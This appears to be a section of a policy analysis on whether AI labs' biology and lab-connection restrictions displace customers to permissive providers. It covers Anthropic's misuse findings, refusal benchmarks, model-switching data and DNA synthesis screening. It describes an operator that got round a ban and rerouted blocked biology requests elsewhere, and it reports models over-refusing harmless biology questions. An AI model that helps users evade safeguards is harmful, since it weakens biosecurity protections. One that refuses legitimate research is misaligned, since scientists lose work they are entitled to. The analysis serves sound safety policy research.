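Total risk rises by 64% in the first case, even though the developer keeps nine tenths of its customers, and falls by 44% in the second, where it loses most of them. The number of customers who leave is therefore a poor measure of whether the restriction reduced risk. The developer needs to know λ for hostile users, which is hard to estimate because they have good reason to look like other customers.

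Even honest customers pose some risk, because they have accidents and intruders can take over their accounts. Moving them to another provider probably adds little to the danger directly, but the careful developer loses revenue that could pay for safety research, and the permissive provider gains it. The careful developer also loses influence over norms, because instrument makers and cloud labs have more reason to build in its checks if many of their customers use its models.

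The careful developer also can't notice misuse if the companies it stops serving take their requests elsewhere. One of those companies may employ someone who misuses its systems, or may unknowingly run an experiment for a hostile client.

### What Anthropic found on its platform

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) shows how much a developer can learn from monitoring. It describes misuse that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases of biological research that could have supported weapons development. The research, on viruses and toxins, could also have led to medicines. Claude helped with planning, computation, data analysis and grant applications, but not with operating laboratory instruments. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that they intended harm. Anthropic banned accounts in these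 cases and withheld the names of the institutions and countries.

Anthropic could see the aims of the research and, in some cases, who was paying for it. One grant application described civilian researchers but placed the work at a military institute. In another case, the data suggested that a research group probably had physical samples of the virus it wanted to modify. In a third, a researcher gave Claude details that were meant to stay out of official progress reports. Anthropic argues that AI companies will increasingly see threats that even governments can't.

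This information can arrive quickly, as a case involving conventional weapons shows. A team developing a guided rocket ran a test that seems to have failed, and within hours it asked Claude why. If a restriction had already driven the team to another provider, Anthropic would probably not have learned of the test.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* describes them as efforts "with potentially concerning activity". Anthropic describes them more mildly, saying that most were ordinary civilian science and some had notable potential for misuse.

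Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication, told The New York Times that they were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. Weber's description goes further than Anthropic's statement on intent, and outsiders can't determine which is more accurate because Anthropic withheld the details. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, since it uses the cases to argue for data retention and trusted access, both of which it controls.

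Some cases are hard to classify as either honest or hostile use. A scientist doing open, funded research on a dangerous virus may intend no harm, yet the results could help a weapons programme. Even with full records, a developer would have trouble judging how much risk this scientist poses.

The findings also support the displacement argument. One operator, which served many life scientists, regained access within days of a ban, then rerouted its biology requests to other companies' more permissive models. It was responding to the biology block rather than a connection restriction, but a similar customer could respond to a connection restriction in the same way. Anthropic would then see less of the work, although in this case it had shared its findings with the other AI companies affected.

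However, Anthropic began investigating that operator because its classifier had blocked a request. A developer can therefore learn from the requests it blocks. It learns less from a ban that everyone knows about in advance, because users who expect a refusal may never ask. This favours blocking risky protocols over banning all laboratory connections, at least if the developer follows up on blocked requests.

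A developer that monitors use without restricting it may discover misuse only after it has given the help. In the two cases involving toxins, Anthropic's classifier let most of the work through by design. Anthropic later banned the accounts, but it could not take back what the researchers had already learned.

### What carbon leakage can teach

Economists have studied a similar problem in climate policy. If one country makes its factories pay for their emissions, some production may move to countries that don't. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) follows a standard definition of carbon leakage as a change in emissions outside a country or region caused by its climate policy. Researchers usually express leakage as a percentage of the emissions cut at home. If leakage exceeds 100%, the policy raises total emissions.

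Across 25 modelling studies, Chen and colleagues found leakage rates from −8.25% to 90%, with a mean of about 27%. (A negative rate means that emissions elsewhere fell too, for example because cleaner technology spread.) Because all these rates are below 100%, every policy would still have reduced total emissions. The review also mentions a study that estimated a rate of 42% for the switch from coal to gas, but according to that study, greater US coal exports and global gas production could push the total above 100%.

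The 27% figure is a leakage rate and should not be used as an estimate of λ, the share of activity that moves. A leakage rate is the harm added elsewhere as a share of the harm removed at home, so it already includes the effect of dirtier production abroad. In the worked example, if 20% of activity moves, risk falls by 0.84 at the careful developer and rises by 0.40 at the permissive provider, which gives a leakage rate of 48%, more than twice λ.

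Studies of firms' actual behavior found no significant effect on international trade in goods, but Chen and colleagues found a clear effect on investment. Some firms seem to keep their existing factories and make new investments elsewhere. A laboratory might similarly keep its current system on the careful developer's model and build its next one on a competitor's. Data from the first few months after a restriction could therefore understate displacement.

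Averages can also hide large differences between industries. *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* (Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu, 2025) estimated a median leakage rate of about 3% in manufacturing but an average of 14%, because some sectors and small open economies had much higher rates.

Resources for the Future's *Leakage in Climate Policy Discourse* separates leakage of emissions from leakage of production or investment. People often treat the two as overlapping, which lets them use environmental arguments to defend measures that protect domestic industry. An AI developer worried about losing drug-discovery customers could similarly present lost sales as a safety problem, but losing customers reduces safety only if those who leave become more dangerous or harder to monitor.

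The comparison with carbon leakage fails in two important ways. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, whereas the risk from AI misuse is concentrated in a few users. Governments can also estimate a factory's emissions, but no one can measure the risk of misuse well. A leakage rate of 10% would be a success for climate policy, but for AI restrictions it could be a disaster if that 10% included the one group able to carry out an attack.

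A steelmaker moves production if that is cheaper, and building a new plant takes years, whereas a hostile user deliberately looks for a permissive provider and may need only a new account. Governments can also charge for the carbon emitted in making imported goods, but an AI developer cannot charge for an experiment designed with someone else's model.

The finding that wider participation reduces leakage probably does carry over to AI. In the models that Chen and colleagues reviewed, covering another 10% of global emissions lowered the leakage rate by about 4.7 percentage points. Who joined also mattered. One study estimated that leakage through lost competitiveness would fall from 28% to 3% if China joined the European Union's efforts. If AI developers adopted a common rule, getting the most attractive alternative provider to join might similarly matter more than adding several small ones.

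### Why a restriction might still work if users leave

A user who switches models because of a restriction may have to accept a worse one. In one of Anthropic's five cases, the company's classifiers blocked high-risk virus research on its better models, and the researcher spent weeks using only the weakest class of model. Anthropic estimates that the researcher got mainly clerical help with analysing data and designing studies. However, Anthropic was assessing its own safeguards, and the researcher used its old models, which may have been worse than the best alternative from another developer.

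Recent work at RAND casts doubt on the argument. Steph Guerra, who leads its research on AI and biotechnology, says her team found open-weight models "quite comparable" to frontier models in capability. The open-weight models' safeguards were also easy and cheap to remove. A permissive provider could therefore be nearly as helpful as the careful developer, with no monitoring.

A weaker model may be even less of an obstacle when the restriction covers only laboratory connections, because turning a finished protocol into commands for a liquid handler takes less scientific knowledge than designing the experiment. Someone who uses several providers could keep using the careful developer's model for the science and move only the tool calls to another developer's model. The connection restriction would then do little to reduce risk, and the careful developer would have to rely on its biology safeguards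 to catch dangerous requests.

Even so, changing providers takes some effort, which will deter some people. Guerra recommends adding friction at every stage of a possible attack, from getting information to obtaining materials and releasing the weapon. She thinks model safeguards might stop a lone actor but would not, by themselves, slow a sophisticated state programme. If she is right, λ is much lower for lone actors than for states, so a restriction could be worthwhile against lone actors even if it is nearly useless against states.

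A user who finds a permissive model still faces other barriers. For example, a company that checks DNA orders can refuse a suspicious one whichever model designed the sequence. Such checks reduce r_B, which makes one developer's restriction less likely to backfire.

Finally, a restriction may change what other developers do. In the worked example, if 60% of the activity moves, total risk rises from 1 to 1.28. If the restriction then sets a norm and the permissive provider improves its safeguards enough to reduce r_B from 2 to 1.2, total risk falls to 0.80. One year at the higher level would take 1.4 years at the lower level to offset. A developer that expected others to follow within a few months could reasonably accept some displacement at first.

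Anthropic writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it once thought its capability thresholds could be good points at which to encourage other companies and governments to require similar safeguards. It still lists setting an example among its methods, but it won't commit to carrying out the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally, which suggests that it no longer counts on others to follow.

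OpenAI and Anthropic now both vet customers for their strongest biology models. Anthropic says it is encouraged by the similar steps its peers have taken. But OpenAI began vetting customers for GPT-Rosalind in April 2026, two months before Anthropic's broad biology block, so the block can't have caused OpenAI's decision. The two companies may have influenced each other in earlier years, or they may have reacted to the same risk. Competitors with less to lose from misuse, or more to gain from Anthropic's customers, may not follow either of them.

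## Do restricted customers move to less careful developers?

Anyone a careful developer turns away can find a more permissive model, and for some biology questions that model may be just as good. It is much less certain how many customers switch, and no published study appears to measure how many science firms have done so because of a limit on laboratory access. The available evidence comes from tests of which requests models refuse, one small comparison of models' answers, and data on the wider market for AI models.

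### Where a refused request could go

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built by SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, of whether models refuse too little or too much. Fifteen specialists wrote its 542 prompts by hand. Of these, 249 cover the narrow set of topics most likely to help someone cause a catastrophe. Another 149 cover dual-use research that verified scientists should be able to discuss but the general public should not. A model serving the public should refuse both groups of prompts and answer the remaining 144, which are harmless, though some come close to a dangerous topic.

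Between April and July 2026, the team ran every prompt ten times on each of 52 models from ten developers. A panel of three other language models judged whether each reply contained what the user had asked for. The table shows one recent model from each developer.

| Developer | Model | Hazardous prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 95% | 86–89% |
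| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% in May, 74% in July | About 98% or more |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 | 80% in May, 68% in July | 95–98% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 67% in May, 52% in July | About 98% or more |
| Z.ai | GLM 5.2 | 33% | About 98% or more |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7 Max | 30–33% | About 98% or more |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | Under 30% | About 98% or more |
| Meta | Llama 3.3 70B | Under 30% | About 98% or more |
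| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Under 30% | About 98% or more |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 9–10% | About 98% or more |

The open-weight models all scored in the lower half. The most cautious, OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B, refused 47% of the hazardous prompts.

A user looking for dangerous answers rarely needs more than one model. DeepSeek-V3.1, the least cautious model, answered 379 of the 398 hazardous prompts at least four times out of ten, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388. Even without the open-weight models, a user with access to the July versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Grok could have got answers to about 60% of the hazardous prompts, none of them from Claude.

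Some users wouldn't have to leave Anthropic. They could switch to its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, which refused only 41% of the hazardous prompts, and Anthropic could still monitor them. Users would also gain little by changing developers to ask about one dangerous topic, which Marshall and colleagues don't name. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on that topic, and it accounts for more than 40% of the hazardous prompts that the four most cautious models failed to refuse.

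SecureBio now repeats the test regularly. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports two large changes between early October and early November 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless prompts on 29 October and 56.7% a week later, while still refusing about 99% of the hazardous ones. Grok 4.7's refusals of hazardous prompts fell from 88.5% to about 80%, and it continued to answer nearly all the harmless ones. Most of the other models from the ten developers changed little.

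Opus 5.5's low score gives honest biologists a stronger reason to leave than Opus 4.8's score did. But it overstates their loss, because SecureBio counts a blocked prompt as a refusal even though Anthropic's apps would pass the question to Opus 5. Developers can refuse most dangerous requests without being this strict. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Beam, a new model, refused 62.9% of the most dangerous prompts and 67.3% of the dual-use ones, and answered 97.2% of the harmless ones.

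Customers who switch developers for looser safeguards can't count on them staying loose. A virologist who moved to Gemini in May because it answered more questions would have had far more questions refused by July. A laboratory that wanted stable behaviour would do better to run an open-weight model on its own computers, because the developer could not tighten the safeguards later. Some honest customers may therefore prefer the models with the least oversight.

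The benchmark provides only limited evidence about whether restricted customers switch to less careful developers. It tests single, direct questions without tools and doesn't check whether the answers are correct. Its hazardous prompts also differ from the ordinary research most science firms do. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) argue that refusal rates alone misrank models on biology research. They compare benign, borderline and dual-use versions of the same task, which is more relevant to a firm choosing a supplier.

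Customers who want laboratory connections have more alternatives than these scores suggest, because no developer is known to ban such connections. If one developer banned them, its customers could probably move to almost any competitor, including one that is careful about biology.

### How good the alternatives are

A permissive model is a poor substitute if its answers are wrong. In September 2026, Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick, a molecular biologist at the University of Birmingham, compared models' answers to a real research question in *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026). The question concerned clinical metagenomics, the sequencing of all the genetic material in a patient's sample to look for an infection. Human DNA can swamp microbial DNA, so laboratories may first break open the human cells with saponin, a soap-like substance, and destroy the DNA released.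 Quick asked how saponin breaks open the cells and why the method works best in very salty conditions.

Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Opus 5 and four open-weight models searched the literature and wrote reports, which Quick graded.

| Model | Effort setting | Grade | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Maximum | 85% | $0.99 | 27 min |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Maximum | 85% | $0.05 | 3 min 27 s |
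| Claude Opus 5 | High | 75% | $2.15 | 7 min 22 s |
| Kimi K3 | High | 75% | $0.61 | 19 min 9 s |
| GLM-5.3 | Maximum | 75% | $0.36 | 4 min 34 s |
| GLM-5.3 | High | 70% | $0.30 | 9 min 10 s |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | High | 70% | $0.07 | 14 min 7 s |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | High | 60% | $0.04 | 4 min 1 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | High | Refused | $0.02 | – |

The test used one prompt and one judge, who had also written the question, and it is unclear from the write-up whether he knew which model had produced each report. The two open-weight models that beat Opus 5 ran at their maximum effort setting, while Opus 5 did not. With both on "high", Kimi K3 tied with Opus 5 and DeepSeek scored 15 points lower. The test is good evidence that a blocked researcher can get a useful answer elsewhere for a few cents, but it only weakly supports the claim that open-weight models are better than Claude at biology.

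It also shows that the researcher may not need to leave Anthropic. When Opus 5.5 declines a request, Opus 5 answers instead, and Opus 5 scored 75%. A customer whose software handles this fallback properly would lose at most ten points on this question by staying.

RAND's finding, mentioned earlier, rests on tests of a few models, but larger evaluations also find that open-weight models are close behind. SaferAI, a non-profit safety organisation, found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and cybersecurity tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's dual-use biology tasks but a third of SecureBio's hazardous prompts. The two organisations used different tasks, and whether a model refuses can depend heavily on the wording of a request.

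SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts the lead of closed models at around four months, and concludes that their safeguards offer little practical security if capable, permissive open-weight models are free to download. That is probably too strong as a general conclusion, because a four-month lead affects honest and hostile users differently. A drug company competes with other drug companies, so using a model that is always four months behind could put it at a permanent disadvantage. Someone planning an attack needs only enough capability for that attack. A restriction delays that person by about four months if today's best closed model has that capability and open-weight models don't, but causes no delay if open-weight models already have it.

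None of these tests involved operating a laboratory. An agent that runs a liquid handler has to issue commands in the right format, recover from errors and keep going for hours. A model that writes a good report on saponin might be bad at this. It is unclear how the open-weight models compare with Claude or GPT on such work.

### How often customers change models

The best data on switching come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one account. Changing models there can be as simple as changing a name in the code. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) combines OpenRouter's data with records from Microsoft's Azure cloud and replaces an earlier 2025 analysis by Fradkin.

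They found that leading models lose their place quickly. The ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had about 60% of usage, yet none had existed ten months earlier. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point in the year. But some of this turnover came from customers switching to newer models from the same company. New versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, for example, took usage mainly from older versions of Sonnet.

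Multihoming, or using several AI providers at once, would make it easier for a restricted customer to leave one of them. On Azure, the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. Most of those firms still gave over 90% of their usage to a single model, which Demirer and colleagues interpret as experimentation. These figures measure multihoming imperfectly, because OpenAI's models were the only widely used ones on Azure at the time, and a firm using three models may have been using only one developer. Azure's records also would not show whether a firm used Claude through Amazon.

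Lower prices alone don't seem to make many customers switch. Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models of similar measured intelligence, yet they usually accounted for a minority of usage through 2025, and about a quarter by December. Customers may have doubted their quality, worried about privacy or wanted better support. On OpenRouter, scientific requests went to more capable models, on average, than requests in any other category except programming. Science firms might therefore be reluctant to accept a weaker model, though a restriction could leave them with no better choice.

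*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student thesis at New York University, uses prices and weekly usage from August 2025 to February 2026 to estimate which models customers treat as substitutes. Lisk grouped the models by developer and quality level, then classed each group as open-source or proprietary. If the price of one group rises by 10%, demand for another group of the same type rises by about 1.3%, while demand for a group of the other type rises by less than 0.1%. Substitution was about 15 times stronger within each type than between the two.

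If customers respond to restrictions as they do to price rises, those leaving Anthropic would mostly go to OpenAI, Google or xAI. In July, the models tested from those companies refused between 52% and 74% of SecureBio's hazardous prompts, so the customers would be moving to less cautious developers, though not the least cautious. All three companies can also monitor their customers, which nobody can do when a laboratory runs a downloaded model.

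But a customer can pay a 10% price increase, whereas a customer refused by one proprietary developer may find that the others refuse too, leaving only open-weight models. Lisk's estimates also rely on small price movements, some of which reflect customers choosing cheaper models within a group.

Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, reports that Chinese open-source models have grown since March from a small fraction of OpenRouter's usage to more than half. Either the divide that Lisk found has since weakened, or new customers arrived who preferred open models from the start. Asplund also reports that total usage nearly tripled while OpenRouter's revenue per unit of text fell by about 60%, which suggests that low prices drove much of the growth. The shift began before Anthropic introduced its broad biology block in June, so the block can't have started it.

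OpenRouter also attracts customers who want to switch easily. A drug company with an enterprise contract probably buys directly from a developer or a large cloud provider, so OpenRouter's totals may overstate how readily such a company would move. The totals measure text processed rather than customers, so a few heavy users of a cheap model can outweigh many laboratories.

### The Fable 5 suspension and the 2025 ownership ban

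Two events abruptly cut customers off from Anthropic's models and might have shown where those customers went. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order took effect at once, so Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. Willison (2026), who was running a script to detect the cut-off, lost access to Fable 5 at 9:59 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. Graham Turner reports in *Anthropic Expands Life Sciences Push With Claude Science* that Fable 5 was due back on 1 July, after about 18 days.

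There appears to be no published analysis of what science firms did during those days, and the suspension would be a poor guide to their behaviour. Customers lost Fable 5 less than four days after its launch on 9 June, so few could have built a laboratory system around it. Biologists lost even less, because Anthropic was already sending almost all their requests to Opus 4.8, which stayed available. Programmers could also return to Opus without leaving Anthropic.

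Even a clear fall in Anthropic's share of OpenRouter during the suspension would be hard to interpret. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights in the same period, so some customers would probably have tried it whether or not Fable was available. Customers also knew that the suspension might be temporary, and a firm that expects its supplier back in a few weeks has less reason to rebuild its software than one facing a permanent restriction.

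In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies with majority Chinese ownership from using its models, and it meant the ban to last. Rival developers saw a chance to win these customers and offered to help them migrate, but it is unclear how many companies accepted.

Even good figures on that ban would be a poor guide to the effects of a customer check for laboratory connections. The barred companies could not stay by passing a check or changing their experiments, so a very high share would have had to move or stop using such models. A biotechnology firm, however, could comply with an approval rule. The ban would be a better guide to a rule that excluded a whole class of customers, such as firms outside the United States.

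Some excluded customers may find a way back in instead of leaving. The operator in Anthropic's misuse report got round a ban and later rerouted its biology requests elsewhere. This is the clearest documented case of displacement in biology, and it suggests that a customer can move only the blocked part of its work and keep the rest where it was. A developer that measured displacement by counting closed accounts would miss such partial moves.

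### What holds customers in place

A firm can test another model in an afternoon, but adopting one for regular work usually takes longer. The firm may need a new agreement on how the supplier stores and uses its data, particularly if it sends patient records or unpublished compounds. It could avoid sending data to a new supplier by running an open-weight model on its own computers, but it would need suitable hardware and staff to maintain the system.

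Work that a laboratory has already tested also makes it harder to switch developers. Anthropic's Claude Science, a workspace for researchers, comes with more than 60 skills and connectors, and laboratories can add their own data and save their procedures. The more a laboratory adds, the more it has to recreate or check after a move. However, Graham Turner reports that each result comes with the code and software environment that produced it. The laboratory can probably keep using finished analyses with another model, much as QuEra's laser controller runs without Claude.

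Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and some companies' security rules may forbid them even on their own servers. Such a rule could lead one firm to a fairly careful model and another to a very permissive one. An American firm could use GPT-oss 120B, the most cautious of the open-weight models that SecureBio tested. A European firm might prefer Mistral, whose models refused only about a tenth of the hazardous prompts.

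When a drug company buys Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, its contract ties it more to the cloud provider than to Anthropic. Each of these providers also offers models from other developers, so the company may be able to switch to one of those without approving a new supplier.

Most of these obstacles matter less to a hostile individual, who has no regulator to satisfy and no validated software to replace. Such a person doesn't need powerful computers either, since companies will run open-weight models for a fee. Demirer and colleagues counted 90 companies running models for customers by late 2025, and more than 20 offered some of the same open models. Each company could screen requests, but a user it refused could try another company. A state weapons programme that works through an ordinary research institute might face the same procurement rules as any other laboratory, though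 it would have more money to get around them.

Ordinary switching costs therefore tend to keep established companies, which pose little risk, from leaving, but they do not stop hostile users. This pattern raised total risk in the earlier calculation, so a low rate of switching among science firms would not show that a restriction was working.

Trusted access could help keep honest customers who have reason to leave, such as virologists doing legitimate but dual-use work. Guerra, at RAND, favours "managed access and not blanket prohibitions" and cites the controlled sharing of human genome data as a precedent. A verified virologist who can use the best model has little reason to settle for a permissive one. It is not known how many researchers apply for access instead of switching developers.

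Anthropic could learn more from changes it has already made. The August update to the biology block reached Anthropic's own platform before it reached Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's. If biology usage recovered first on Anthropic's platform, while programming usage changed similarly on all four, the block had probably been driving biologists away. The sudden improvement in Opus 5.5's answers to harmless questions in early November allows a similar comparison. Both comparisons would measure the effect of blocking biology questions. To learn how laboratories respond to a connection restriction, a developer would have to introduce one gradually, starting with some customers or kinds of equipment, and compare how many customers stayed with and without it.

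## What happened when DNA synthesis companies screened orders voluntarily?

Companies that make DNA to order have faced the same problem for much longer than AI developers. Since the late 2000s, careful suppliers have paid to screen their customers and orders, while competitors have been free to skip the checks. The careful suppliers have stayed in business, and they include some of the largest firms in the industry. But voluntary screening never covered the whole market, and several of the firms that screen want the law to require it of every supplier.

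### What screening involves and what it costs

A laboratory, or an AI agent working for it, sends a supplier a DNA sequence, and the supplier makes the DNA and ships it. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) describes two checks on such orders. Software compares the sequence with databases of pathogens and toxins, and staff review any match. The supplier also checks who the customer is, where they work, whether they appear on a restricted-party list and whether the order has a plausible scientific purpose. It can then ship the order, refuse it or ask for more information.

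Most of the expense of screening is staff time. Some screening software is free, but someone with scientific training has to review ambiguous matches and question the customer. RAND assumes this costs €100 per flagged order, which it considers cautious because some companies cite $20 for a customer check. Compliance staff at screening companies expected a mandatory system to flag between 0.5% and 4% of orders. Averaged over all orders, €100 reviews would then add between €0.50 and €4 per order, or up to a tenth of the price of a €40 order.

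RAND also estimates that a mandatory system would raise the total cost of ordering DNA by about 20%, including research organisations' paperwork. But synthetic DNA is usually less than 1% of a research budget, so the whole budget would rise by at most 0.2%. Screening can therefore put a supplier at a serious disadvantage even if its customers could easily afford it, because customers choosing between two quotes compare the price of the DNA rather than the cost of the project.

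The cost disadvantage for companies that screen may be growing. NTI's *Biosecurity Innovation and Risk Reduction*, an older report, found that screening was becoming more expensive relative to suppliers' other costs, which increased the pressure to cut back on it. For *Competitive Compliance*, Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026) interviewed suppliers and their customers, and nearly all said the biggest cost came from not knowing what counts as good enough screening. Suppliers worried that they were spending more than their competitors, and scientists didn't know which orders a company would flag or what documents it would want. *Competitive Compliance* argues for a legal mandate, which would settle these questions, so Hovde, Weathers and Franz had a reason to emphasise them.

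Screening rarely stops honest customers. RAND estimates that false positives and rejections currently affect less than 0.001% of orders, and expects wrongful refusals to reach between 0.01% and 0.11% if suppliers become legally liable for mistakes. These rates are far below the rate at which Anthropic's first biology classifier for Fable 5 blocked harmless exam questions. Exam questions and DNA orders are not directly comparable, but a safeguard burdens customers much less when it can look for a fairly well-defined set of dangerous items.

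### The consortium and its limits

Scientists synthesised poliovirus in 2002, which showed that DNA synthesis could be misused. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that private organisations then developed screening software, and DNA suppliers formed consortia to share the work. The best known is the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, founded in 2009. The US government issued its first guidance, also voluntary, in 2010.

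Consortium members follow a common protocol that requires them to screen sequences and verify customers. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, explain that the protocol was meant to reduce "venue shopping", in which a buyer tries several suppliers until one agrees to sell. It set shared baselines for what counts as a match, when to escalate an order and which records to keep.

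Members' decisions can still differ under the protocol because each company keeps its own database of flagged sequences and handles them in its own way. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* warns that a customer could exploit these differences by sending the same order to several companies. Similarly, even if every AI developer promised to block risky lab protocols, a user could look for one whose classifier missed a particular request.

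The consortium has long claimed that its members account for about 80% of the global gene synthesis market. RAND traces this figure to 2009 and says nobody has verified it. By a more recent estimate, five large suppliers, all members, earn 45% to 50% of global revenue. Hovde and colleagues report an expert estimate that 20% of orders go unscreened, but this could simply be the consortium's 80% subtracted from 100%, rather than independent support for its claim.

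Known screening covers a much smaller share of companies than of sales. RAND cites a map of 1,000 suppliers in 81 countries, of which 69 are known to screen and 16 are known not to. The practices of the rest are mostly unknown. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) gives a total of more than 700 suppliers from the same map. Large suppliers screen most of the DNA that honest customers buy, but a hostile customer needs only one supplier that doesn't screen.

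It is unclear whether the consortium has any rule on how members should treat non-members. As a voluntary body, it can't require outsiders to screen orders or stop them from selling DNA. A member that refuses a suspicious order also can't always warn someone who could act. Suppliers that RAND interviewed had contacts in the United States and the United Kingdom but knew of none for the EU, and they didn't know what the authorities did with their reports.

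Voluntary screening also performed poorly in practice: in a 2024 test, most of the suppliers approached shipped material that they should have stopped.

### Did customers move to suppliers that don't screen?

No one appears to have published a measurement of how many customers have moved. RAND's interviews with suppliers offer some evidence, but the suppliers disagreed. Some worried that screening would drive customers to illicit sellers or lead them to buy their own synthesis machines. Others had seen no harm to their business, though those with large, changing customer bases admitted they might not notice a small loss. Some thought that explaining the checks would keep customers from leaving, while others expected anyone with a tight deadline to go elsewhere regardless.

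Most of the suppliers interviewed favoured mandatory screening, saying they couldn't compete with companies that don't screen or that ignore the results. They would benefit from a rule that raised their competitors' costs, so their claim is weak evidence that they had lost many orders.

Researchers told Hovde and colleagues that US biotechnology firms increasingly buy cheap bulk DNA from China. Only one Chinese supplier had attested that it followed the US government's voluntary screening framework, although some others belong to the consortium. Customers may be buying from China to avoid screening, but lower manufacturing costs could also explain the trend, and honest customers have little reason to avoid a check that almost never stops an order.

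RAND's model of EU policy assumes a similar difference between honest and hostile customers. A mandatory rule would reduce orders placed in the EU by only 0.6%, but it would stop just 35% of attacks, because most of the remaining attackers would order from foreign suppliers. The model compares that rule with two weaker policies.

| EU policy | Average yearly cost | Average yearly benefit | Attacks stopped |
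|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance | €38 million | €180 million | 1% |
| Condition of EU research funding | €140 million | €920 million | 6% |
| Mandatory screening | €660 million | €4.1 billion | 35% |

The 1% is only what new voluntary guidance would add to existing practice, not the total value of the consortium's screening. The estimated benefits depend heavily on expert guesses about rare disasters. RAND assumes roughly a 1% chance in 2027 of a biological event as harmful as COVID-19, and mandatory screening would not be worth its cost if the true chance were below 0.06%. Sentinel Bio, whose co-founders publicly support mandatory screening, commissioned the study.

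If the model is roughly right, firms mostly stay and attackers mostly leave, and the same might happen under a connection restriction. But the model can't confirm this behaviour, because it is an assumption based on interviews and published research.

### The move towards a legal requirement

The US federal government first tried to change suppliers' behaviour through their customers. In a 2024 framework, it told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen orders. This gave foreign suppliers a reason to screen too, because US buyers make an estimated 30% to 40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA.

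According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, the first stage of the US screening framework was due to start on 26 April 2025 and covered sequences of at least 200 nucleotides, the units of DNA. A stricter stage, planned for October 2026, would lower the threshold to 50 nucleotides. But on 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. His order also called for screening to cover research without federal funding.

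The replacement was still pending in March 2026, about seven months after the deadline, according to Mehta and Hopkins. Hovde and colleagues write that federally funded researchers must still buy from suppliers that screen. Epstein and colleagues conclude instead that the 2025 order revoked the earlier requirements and left it unclear what would follow. Both the Biden and Trump administrations supported screening, but suppliers had less certainty in early 2026 than they had been promised two years earlier.

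US Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act in early 2026. The bill would require DNA suppliers to check both orders and customers, with exemptions for clearly non-hazardous material, according to Mint's *AI is making bioweapons easier to design*. Mehta and Hopkins call it the first bipartisan bill to require screening by private companies. Legislators in New York and California have introduced their own bills. The EU's proposed Biotech Act would also make screening mandatory, with fines of up to 5% of a company's annual global revenue, and Mehta and Hopkins expect it to be adopted in 2027.

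In June 2026, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined scientists and former officials in an open letter asking Congress to act that session. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) calls for checks on DNA orders and on the machines that make DNA. It also asks suppliers to keep records so that investigators could trace a dangerous order that passed the check. Later that month, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) warned the White House science office that some suppliers may not screen thoroughly or keep records of past orders.

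Eight executives from three DNA synthesis companies (Twist Bioscience, Ansa Biotechnologies and ATUM) signed the letter. One of them, James Diggans of Twist, also chairs the consortium's board. No executive signed from IDT, GenScript or Thermo Fisher, which together with Twist control much of the bulk market. This doesn't show that they oppose a mandate, since the organisers may not have asked them to sign. A co-founder of Emerald Cloud Lab also signed, so at least one figure from the cloud-lab business supports mandatory checks on the material these laboratories use.

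The signatories argue that AI may soon remove the knowledge barriers that have kept people from making biological weapons, and that screening is well understood and causes little disruption. They also want a national standard to prevent conflicting state laws. They don't cite unfair competition from companies that skip the checks. That complaint comes from RAND's interviews and from Hovde and colleagues, who argue that a universal rule would stop safety from being a commercial disadvantage.

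A mandate could also favour the companies that ask for it, because a large supplier can spread the fixed cost over more orders. Mehta and Hopkins consider this a real risk. Hovde and colleagues doubt it, because screening software is cheap and small suppliers often know their customers well. AI executives give up very little by supporting the letter, because the law they want would regulate another industry.

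### How similar are AI developers?

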